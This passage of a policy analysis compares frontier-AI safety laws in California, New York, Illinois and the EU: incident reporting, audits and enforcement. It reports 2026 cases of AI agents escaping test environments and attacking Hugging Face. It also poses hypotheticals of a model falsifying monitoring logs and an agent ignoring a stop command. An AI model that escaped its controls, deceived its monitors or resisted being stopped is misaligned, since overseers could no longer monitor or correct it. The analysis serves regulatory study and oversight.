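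The law's list of harms determines which risks its reporting system must cover. According to CalMatters, critics complain that the definition omits environmental damage, disinformation, racism and sexism. These harms usually build up gradually, and none of the three routes in the definition describes them. A large developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without publishing anything about them.

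A company may cover more hazards, but the act gives it little reason to. The act defines a frontier AI framework as a set of rules for catastrophic risks, so the Attorney General might be unable to enforce an extra chapter about companion chatbots. If a court did treat the chapter as part of the framework, the company would have more legal obligations to meet.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the act's clear and narrow scope and argues that the framework and reporting rules should produce the information policymakers need to refine the law later. A longer list of harms would also require more tests and documents, and might spread a company's safety staff across problems that other laws handle better. But companies report mainly on the hazards already listed, so the act is better suited to showing legislators that biological risk is growing than to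 alerting them to a danger they left out.

When Mission Local asked about the act's limits after the Hugging Face attack, Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act's built-in process for updates is an annual review by the Department of Technology, which covers only the definitions of the models and developers under the act, not the definition of catastrophic risk. The review could therefore lead legislators to include more companies and models without adding any new kinds of harm.

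## Reporting safety incidents to the government

Incident reports describe what has gone wrong, while frameworks and transparency reports describe what a developer expects could go wrong. SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report incidents, but only those on a short list. AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, and the state concluded that the best-known case was not on the list.

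### Three uses for an incident report

Officials may want a report because people are in danger now. If a model has helped someone release a virus, officials need to know within hours, but they only need to know what happened, where, and whether it is still going on. The report has to reach somebody who can close a building or send ambulances.

Governments may also want to learn from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, whether because a safeguard worked or by luck. Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. If one in twenty thefts of model weights leads to an injury, a rule that requires reports only after an injury would miss nineteen of every twenty chances to learn how thieves get in. Reports meant for learning can arrive a few days late with little harm, but they need to be detailed, including about the company's own mistakes,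 and other companies need some way to hear about them.

Legislators can also use reports as evidence for later rules. To do this, they need counts that an agency has collected in the same way over several years, because one alarming report can't show whether models deceive their developers more often than they used to.

A reporting system that suits one purpose can be poor for another. Three sentences may be enough to report an emergency, but not to study what went wrong. SB 53's findings mention informing authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks" and monitoring AI's effects after release. These cover responding to emergencies and gathering evidence, but the findings don't mention near misses. The EU has drafted guidance on a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a law firm's summary, lists early warning,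 corrective measures and accountability among the purposes of that duty. Accountability makes it harder to learn from near misses, because companies that expect punishment have a reason to disclose less.

### The four classes of critical safety incident

The act calls a reportable event a critical safety incident and defines four classes, which appear in the text that AGORA reproduces.

One class of reportable incident is accessing, altering or copying a frontier model's weights without authorisation, if this results in death or bodily injury. A single minor injury is enough. But the developer would not have to report a theft under this class if nobody was killed or injured, even if a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of the world's best model.

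Another class is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This most naturally means harm from a disaster that meets the act's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property losses. Suppose a group uses a model to make a toxin that could kill hundreds, but the toxin works badly and three people fall ill. The Attorney General could argue that the risk materialised when the group released the toxin, and that the three illnesses are the resulting harm. The company would reply that three illnesses are not a catastrophe, and would probably win. The state would then have no right to a report on an attack that nearly succeeded.

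Incidents in the loss-of-control class must also involve death or bodily injury. The act doesn't define "loss of control", but an agent that ignores a command to stop would be a fair example. If such an agent disables a hospital's equipment and a patient is hurt, the developer must report the incident. The developer doesn't have to report an agent that disables a warehouse without hurting anyone, unless the damage is catastrophic.

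Only the deception class can apply when no harm has occurred. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Suppose a company uses a model to write software, and the model falsifies the activity logs that staff use to monitor it. The company doesn't have to report this if staff had set up the situation to test whether the model would tamper with logs. If it happened during ordinary work, the company must report it only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgment first and has to give its reasons only if it files a report, so no official sees its reasoning when it decides not to.

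Legislators narrowed some of the bill's classes of reportable incident, which made it harder for the reporting rules to cover near misses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this change among the legislators' concessions to the bill's opponents.

The act's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" more widely. The definition includes theft or alteration of weights that causes property damage or loss, even if nobody is injured, and the chapter applies to any foundation model, not only those above the compute threshold. But the chapter uses the term only to decide which employees are "covered", namely those responsible for handling the risk of such incidents. The wider definition may therefore give special protection to an engineer who guards the weights of a smaller model, but it doesn't widen the company's duty to report. If thieves used stolen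 weights to cause $100 million in damage and hurt nobody, the developer still would not have to report it to the state under the class for stolen weights.

### Fifteen days, or twenty-four hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Because the deadline depends on discovery, a company that monitors its models poorly will report later than one that monitors them closely. Newsom's September 2026 order cited AI agents whose activity had gone undetected for months, so the delay could be long.

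The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may add information later in an amended report. The act doesn't require the developer to explain what caused the incident or what it has changed since. By contrast, the EU's AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires reporting "possible corrective measures" along with the incident.

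If the developer learns that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline shortens to 24 hours. The developer must report to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, which could be the police or a public safety agency instead of the Office of Emergency Services.

This emergency rule has a gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights becomes one only when somebody dies or is hurt. If a developer learned that thieves planned to use its model in an attack the next day, SB 53 would not require it to warn anyone beforehand. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, but the rule is meant for those that might hesitate.

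### Who may read the report

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, houses the reporting portal in its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The office accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. A company could therefore report an AI agent's attack on its own systems. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

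The office or the Attorney General may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other suitable state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The act does not set up a channel for passing reports to other AI developers, who may have the same weakness, or to companies that an attacker might target next.

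The public can't obtain the reports either. California's Public Records Act gives people a right to request government documents, but SB 53 exempts incident reports from it. The legislature's stated reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is convincing when a report describes an unrepaired security flaw. But the exemption has no end date, so it still applies after the developer has fixed the flaw and retired the model, when the case for secrecy is weaker.

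The office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary instead of the reports themselves, beginning on January 1, 2027. The summary must contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Anonymity is difficult when the law covers so few companies. If the office has reviewed only two incidents in a year, it could tell legislators little more than the number of incidents without identifying the developers.

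California might also stop receiving some reports. The office can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers could then choose to comply with that rule instead, even if it doesn't require them to report to California.

### Deadlines in New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have counted the theft of model weights as a safety incident if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt. Amendments in 2026 replaced that definition with one modelled on California's four classes, so New York will receive reports of much the same events as California, but sooner.

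The European rules depend less on injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of showing that they comply, turns that phrase into deadlines. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

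| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must then send a final report within 60 days.

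A company has longer to report a death than a security breach, probably because a breach can spread while officials wait, whereas it may take time to establish that a model contributed to a death. California's shorter deadline depends on whether the danger is continuing, not on the type of harm.

### A theft in March and an attack three weeks later

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best model. Nobody is hurt. On March 22, the thieves use their copy to attack a hospital's network, and a patient suffers a serious injury. On March 25, the developer learns that the attackers used its model.

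| Date | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1: the developer discovers the theft | No report | No report | First report to the AI Office by March 6 |
| March 22: the attack injures a patient | No report yet, because the developer doesn't know of its model's role | No report yet | An update on the theft is due by April 3 if the first report arrived on March 6 |
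| March 25: the developer learns that its model was used | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by April 9 | Report to the state by March 28 | First report on the injury by April 9 |

If the attack is still putting lives at risk on March 25, California's 24-hour rule also applies, and the developer must alert an appropriate authority by March 26. If the patient has died, the European deadline for the second report is earlier, on April 4.

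California could thus receive the report 39 days after the developer discovered the theft. A 15-day deadline that ran from the theft would have expired on March 16, six days before the attack. Six days' warning might not have saved the patient, because nobody would have known which hospital was the target, but investigators could have looked for the thieves and the state would have had a reason to tell hospitals to check their defences.

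The outcome is stranger if the thieves want money. Suppose they use the model to take $900 million from banks, directing each step themselves and injuring no one. That amount is below the billion-dollar threshold, and even a theft above it would probably not qualify, because humans supervised the model. The company would never have to file a report in California, even though it had lost control of its most valuable product and outsiders had used it to rob banks.

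### The agent incidents of 2026

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two models OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face in late July 2026, and that OpenAI's agents had been getting out of their test environments for months before that. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press chronology, also covers Google.

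OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's view that the case did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That is easy to accept for the three classes that depend on harm, because nobody reported an injury or a catastrophe. Those classes don't apply even though agents breaking into another company against their developer's wishes is close to the ordinary meaning of "loss of control".

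The class for deception is a closer call. The models got past their developer's controls. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, which is not obviously a test "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion for evaluations might not apply. An unsupervised attack on an outside company also arguably demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the behavior must be "deceptive", and an agent that escapes through a weak point in its test environment has evaded a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. The case would be stronger if the agent hid its activity from the people monitoring it. An escape can go unnoticed for a long time without the agent hiding it, since the monitoring may have been poor.

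The state's conclusion was therefore defensible, but another official could have read the same words differently. A company deciding alone whether to report would have had a strong incentive to choose the narrower reading.

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the July attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident, like most of California's, depends on an event's consequences. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explained that a malfunction must lead directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that enters a company's systems, looks around and leaves may cause none of these.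 The code of practice reduces the problem by listing serious cybersecurity breaches separately, but someone still has to decide which breaches are serious.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems after a service that distributes software. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Informal contact may be enough to manage an emergency, but it leaves no standard record to count or compare with later incidents.

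Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the Commission's response the first test of how it enforces these rules. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that some lawyers dispute that the AI Act applies at all. One argument is that the Act's research exemption covers models still in testing. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

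California had other ways to act. Its attorney general investigated OpenAI after the attack and sued the company on November 16. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over far more than an incident report contains, but it begins only after officials know that something has happened. In this case, they knew because OpenAI had disclosed the attack.

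### Proposals for a wider definition

Pho reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The bill's incident-reporting rules support his view. They would have required a report within 72 hours of events that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft of its weights, and a critical failure of the controls on it. To show that the July attack had to be reported, someone would still have had to argue that it increased the risk of critical harm, but not that a model had deceived anyone or that anyone had been hurt.

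CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described Newsom's September order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

In August, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked for its own amendment to SB 53. It would make the law cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and require developers to monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The July attack would plainly count, and because of the word "could", conduct would count even if it caused no harm.

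The proposal is too broad because, read literally, it might cover any model that does well in a hacking test, since success shows that the model could get past somebody's defences. Legislators could fix this by requiring reports only of conduct outside the test environment. The proposal is also too narrow. It covers what models do to other companies but not the theft of a model's weights, so it would change nothing in the March example until the hospital attack.

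### The cost of hearing about everything

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised starting with a narrow list of harms so that trivial reports would not bury serious ones. The strength of that argument depends on how many reports the office can read and how well it can sort them. Suppose its staff can examine about 200 reports a year. The figures below are invented.

| What developers must report | Reports a year | Serious cases among them | Serious cases that staff examine |
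|---|---|---|---|
| Events that have injured someone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Those events, plus escapes from test environments and thefts of weights | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| Any failure of a safety control, with reports chosen at random | 5,000 | 60 | 2 or 3 |
| Any failure of a safety control, after good sorting | 5,000 | 60 | 54 |

Good sorting here means a quick check that keeps 90% of the serious cases and only 3% of the rest, which leaves about 202 reports to examine. The widest definition does worse than the narrowest when reports are selected at random but best of all with good sorting, though it would require companies to write 5,000 reports. The middle definition does well without any sorting, so it is the safer choice for a new agency. Ziosi and co-authors count the sorting of incident information among the design choices that will shape California's system for years. Michael Chen, one of the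 co-authors, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

The EU's draft guidance for high-risk systems limits the number of reports by narrowing which incidents companies must report. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, companies need to report a breach of fundamental rights only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. The guidance also explains how the AI Act reduces duplicate reports when one event triggers duties under several laws, to avoid "reporting fatigue". American developers could face a similar problem, since from 2027 they may have to report one event to two states and the EU, under three deadlines and on different forms.

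Narrow definitions are easier to apply consistently, an advantage that sorting can't provide. A company can tell fairly easily whether someone has been injured. Judging whether an event "materially increased" a risk is much harder, and two honest companies might answer differently. Their reports would then be a poor basis for statistics, because a rise in the numbers could mean that there were more incidents or only that companies' lawyers had become more cautious. Specific triggers avoid much of this problem, because it is mostly a question of fact whether someone copied the weights without permission or an agent entered a system without authorization.

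### Candour and the fear of prosecution

A wider reporting duty works only if companies obey it, and they have a reason not to when the state could not otherwise learn of an event. A large developer that conceals a reportable deception faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation. If it puts the chance of discovery at one in ten, the expected penalty is no more than $100,000. An honest report could delay a launch worth far more than that. The company also risks its reputation if the concealment comes out, for example through a whistleblower, but a fine of this size adds little further deterrence.

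A company will write more frankly if competitors and journalists can't read its report, but its lawyers may fear the Attorney General most. SB 53 doesn't stop the Attorney General from using an incident report as evidence that the company broke its own framework or misled the public. A report on a deceptive model must also explain why the incident qualifies, which means conceding in writing that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. To reassure companies, the European Commission states in its reporting template that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. That removes one fear, but the facts in the report may still be damaging.

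California could treat reports of injuries and near misses differently. Developers would still have to report injuries, with no special protection. For near misses, the law could bar the state from using the report itself in a penalty case, much as aviation regulators give some protection to pilots who report their own mistakes. The protection should not cover the conduct described in the report, because a reckless company could then escape liability by filing first. Prosecutors could still prove the same facts from other evidence, such as internal emails or employee testimony. They would lose the use of the company's written admission, but a well-advised company has little reason to make one under the present rules.

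## How New York, Illinois and the European Union differ

New York and Illinois copied most of California's SB 53, including its definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk. They differ from California mainly in who checks what companies write. Of the four regimes, only the European Union's gives a regulator power over a dangerous model itself. In 2025, New York's legislature also voted for a direct limit on dangerous models, but it repealed the limit before the law took effect.

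### What New York gave up

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed that June, contained two outcome duties. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer could not deploy the model if doing so would still create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model's conduct that had no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

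The state attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to stop a release. The bill also counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, unless the company was only training, developing or testing models, so a company could have broken the ban by using a dangerous model to run its payroll, even if it released nothing.

Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. That overstates the power, because the attorney general would have chosen when to sue but a court would have decided the case. Developers still had a fair complaint about uncertainty, since they might have had to decide on a release long before the first ruling.

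Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a chapter amendment, a second law that rewrites the first. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the Act's original rules with ones close to SB 53.

| | Bill of June 2025 | Act as amended in March 2026 |
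|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
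| Officials' access to the safety rules | Nearly unredacted, on request | No such right |
| Injunctions | Yes | None in the act, though other laws still apply |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Dropping the requirement to keep test records may matter almost as much as dropping the ban. Readers can learn from a summary that a model failed to help novices make a virus, but they need the questions and the scoring method to judge whether the test was too easy. The June bill would have required companies to keep that information for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

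The change from spending to revenue also weakens the rules for some developers. A start-up that has spent $400 million on training a frontier model but has not yet sold anything would have had every duty under the June bill. The amended act gives it only a smaller developer's duties and sets no civil penalty for breaking them.

### What New York added

The amendment also strengthened parts of the law. It added SB 53's requirements for a transparency report on each new model and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, neither of which was in the June bill. It extended the ban on false statements, which had covered only the documents the bill required, to anything a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk.

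New York's RAISE Act requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" ten subjects, whereas California's SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* misses this difference when it calls the two states' frameworks identical. Two vague sentences about virus testing might satisfy California's law but not New York's.

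The biggest addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers. The office receives the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk, and it can write regulations to implement the act. The amendment also lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring companies to provide information after a critical safety incident. The office could therefore make companies explain what caused an incident, which neither state's reporting form requires.

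It is less clear whether the office could demand a report on stolen model weights when nobody has been hurt. It can require additional reporting, but a company could argue that legislators deliberately limited incidents to four classes. The office almost certainly can't set a maximum level of risk, because its extra power concerns only information. *Senate Bill S10456*, a separate New York proposal for minimum standards, is in committee.

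New York will also have the public register that California lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company's main owners and the people who will answer officials' questions, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The act gives the office no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, so this is registration rather than licensing. The penalty for not filing is small for such companies, at $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) plus any unpaid costs.

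New York's office is inside a financial regulator, which may make it easier to share reports with other states. Narayan (2026) proposes using a secure platform that financial regulators already have, in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. The amended act lets the office send reports to other government bodies at its discretion and, unlike California's law, doesn't require it to weigh trade secrets first. But New York omitted California's whistleblower chapter, so its office may hear less from employees. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

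### Outside audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the third state with such duties and the first to require an independent audit every year. California's legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 53. The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

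The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text (a stage before final passage), sets out how an audit works:

1. The developer hires an auditor with access to experts in frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
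3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes the Illinois law as allowing "independent inspections of AI systems". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) more accurately describes audits that confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. Suppose a developer's framework allows a release if the model's filters block 90% of requests for help with a virus. The auditor can check that the company ran the test and that the filters reached 90%. One request in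 ten may be far too many to let through, but the auditor doesn't have to judge that.

The audit still fixes a weakness in SB 53, which relies largely on tips to reveal broken promises. Illinois requires an auditor to check for them every year, and the attorney general receives a signed report that could support a lawsuit. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Auditing companies against their own promises also gives them another reason to promise little.

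John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, covers all three state laws. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois follows this approach, since its auditors check companies' own rules rather than replacing them with the state's.

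### The European duties and the code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to more models than the state laws because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The Act has no revenue threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, and can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

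Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and tampering. They must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The duty to mitigate goes further than the American state laws, which require a large developer to reduce risk only as its own framework provides. However, the Act doesn't state how much risk is acceptable.

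A developer that signs the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer defines an acceptable level for each risk in advance and promises to go ahead with a model only if the risk stays within that level. It sends the Commission's AI Office its framework and a report on each model. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

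The EU code requires companies to consider harmful manipulation, which they could leave out of an American framework because it isn't one of SB 53's three routes to catastrophe. As under the Seoul commitments, each company still sets its own risk limit, which is a weakness, but a regulator now sees the reasoning and can dispute it. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, but companies that refuse still have the same legal duties.

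The public learns less from this arrangement than the AI Office does. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks but allows redactions. Signers of the European code need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. An outside researcher comparing companies may learn more from the documents California requires, even though the AI Office knows more than any California official. Herbosch notes that the Act also allows European regulators to share confidential information with their American counterparts.

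### What officials can do about a dangerous model

The duties in Article 55 began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Suppose a new model appears to give novices good instructions for making a virus, and its developer followed its own framework exactly. In California and New York, the attorney general would have no case under the frontier AI laws unless the developer had misled the public or failed to make a required filing. In Illinois, the auditor would report that the developer had complied.

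The Commission can demand the developer's test results. If those are insufficient, it can require access to the model and evaluate it, with outside experts if it wishes. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can request that the developer improve its safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that refuses can be fined.

The European Union's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, whereas New York could seek at most $3 million for a repeat violation.

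The Commission can use these powers only after it learns of the danger. Each step takes time, and people may keep using the model in the meantime. The power to restrict or recall a model applies to the European market, so it may not stop a company from using a model only inside its American offices.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same thresholds as California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
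| **What they must publish** | Framework and transparency reports | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| **Who checks** | Attorney general | Financial Services office and attorney general | Yearly outside auditor, emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office, and outside evaluators under the code |
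| **What officials can order** | Nothing about the model | More reporting, but nothing about the model | Nothing about the model | Documents, access for testing, safeguards, restriction or recall |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The federal order against state AI laws

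President Trump has tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws, as Congress had considered doing. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a moratorium that would have kept states from enforcing almost any rule on AI, but Congress later removed it from the budget bill containing it, as the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* recounts. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

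A president can't cancel a state law by order. Overriding state law with federal law (preemption) generally requires an act of Congress or an agency rule made under one. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. Six months after the order, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Congress had stalled while states kept legislating, though with narrower bills than before. *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (Goodwin, 2026) counted more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures that year.

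### The case for one national rule

The order's stated reason, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, is that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. Londono (2026) likewise argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. That may be true of AI law in general, but it is a weak objection to the frontier laws, because few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and those that can afford it have only light duties until their revenue passes $500 million.

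An article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* argues more convincingly that a state rule that changes how companies train models changes them for the whole country, because an AI company can't afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. A farmer, by contrast, can build one kind of pig pen for Californian customers and another for everyone else. The argument would be strong against a state that dictated training methods, and it had some force against New York's original ban on release. It has much less force against the present laws, which mostly require documents. None of the three state acts forbids what another requires, so a company can comply with all of them by meeting the strictest rule on each point.

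The states' agreement answers the complaint about a patchwork, but it strengthens Thierer's objection, in testimony for the hearing “AI at a Crossroads”, that state experiments don't work when one or two large states in effect set the rules for everybody. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards their laws as a national standard in practice. People in the other 47 states had no vote on those laws. But they benefit from anything the companies publish, and the companies bear most of the direct cost, so the objection would be stronger if a state law kept a useful model off the market.

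### The case for state experiments

Supporters of state AI laws reply that Congress can learn from those laws. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reviewed state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found growing agreement that could serve as a template for a federal law. Ziosi and co-authors expect California's experience to provide evidence for federal policy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* is more cautious, noting that states and countries still disagree on definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation.

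OpenAI has in effect accepted part of this argument. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. OpenAI would be unlikely to propose this if it found the state rules unworkable, though it might well prefer them to something stricter.

The state laws are flawed as experiments, however, because OpenAI and its main competitors will be subject to all three of them as well as the AI Act, leaving no similar companies for comparison. If these companies become more careful in 2028, nobody will be able to tell whether the cause was Illinois's auditors, New York's office or the Commission's fines. The states can still learn what an audit costs, whether auditors find broken promises, and how many companies file on time.

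Much of the dispute depends on whether a federal law would let states set stricter rules (a floor) or prevent them from doing so (a ceiling). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a weak federal law should not override any state law on frontier AI, and that even a strong one should override only state rules on the specific subjects it covers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an early text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that its sponsor has since revised, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. States could not have added stronger duties on those subjects, even if the federal ones were weak.

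The states have already offered a compromise. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three state laws allow a company to meet certain state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. California and New York accept a federal substitute only for incident reporting, and New York still requires a copy of each report. The engrossed Illinois text would accept a federal standard for the whole act, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

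## The objection that the laws regulate procedure and leave risk untouched

A developer can publish every document SB 53 requires, on time, and still release a dangerous model. Critics of procedural duties conclude that such a law creates paperwork and leaves the danger where it was. In steps, the objection runs:

1. A law reduces risk only if it changes what developers build, secure or release.
2. SB 53 doesn't require any particular level of safety.
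3. A developer that finds its own framework inconvenient can weaken it by publishing a new one.
4. SB 53 therefore doesn't change what developers build, secure or release, so it doesn't reduce risk.

The same objection applies to the New York and Illinois laws because they copy most of SB 53. It applies less to the EU's AI Act, since the Commission can restrict or recall a model.

### The four gaps

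ARI supplied much of the material for this objection in November 2025, when it argued against making SB 53 the national standard. It named four gaps:

- Verification: the state has no routine way to check that companies keep their commitments.
- Standards: the commitments don't have to be any good. A large developer could publish a framework amounting to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks".
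- Updating: only new legislation can change whom the law covers. California passes hundreds of bills a year, so it can probably keep up, but Congress can take years to amend a law even when its members agree on the need.
- Emergency response: no official gains the power to act quickly if a catastrophe is under way or about to happen.

ARI adds that the act doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model people are already using.

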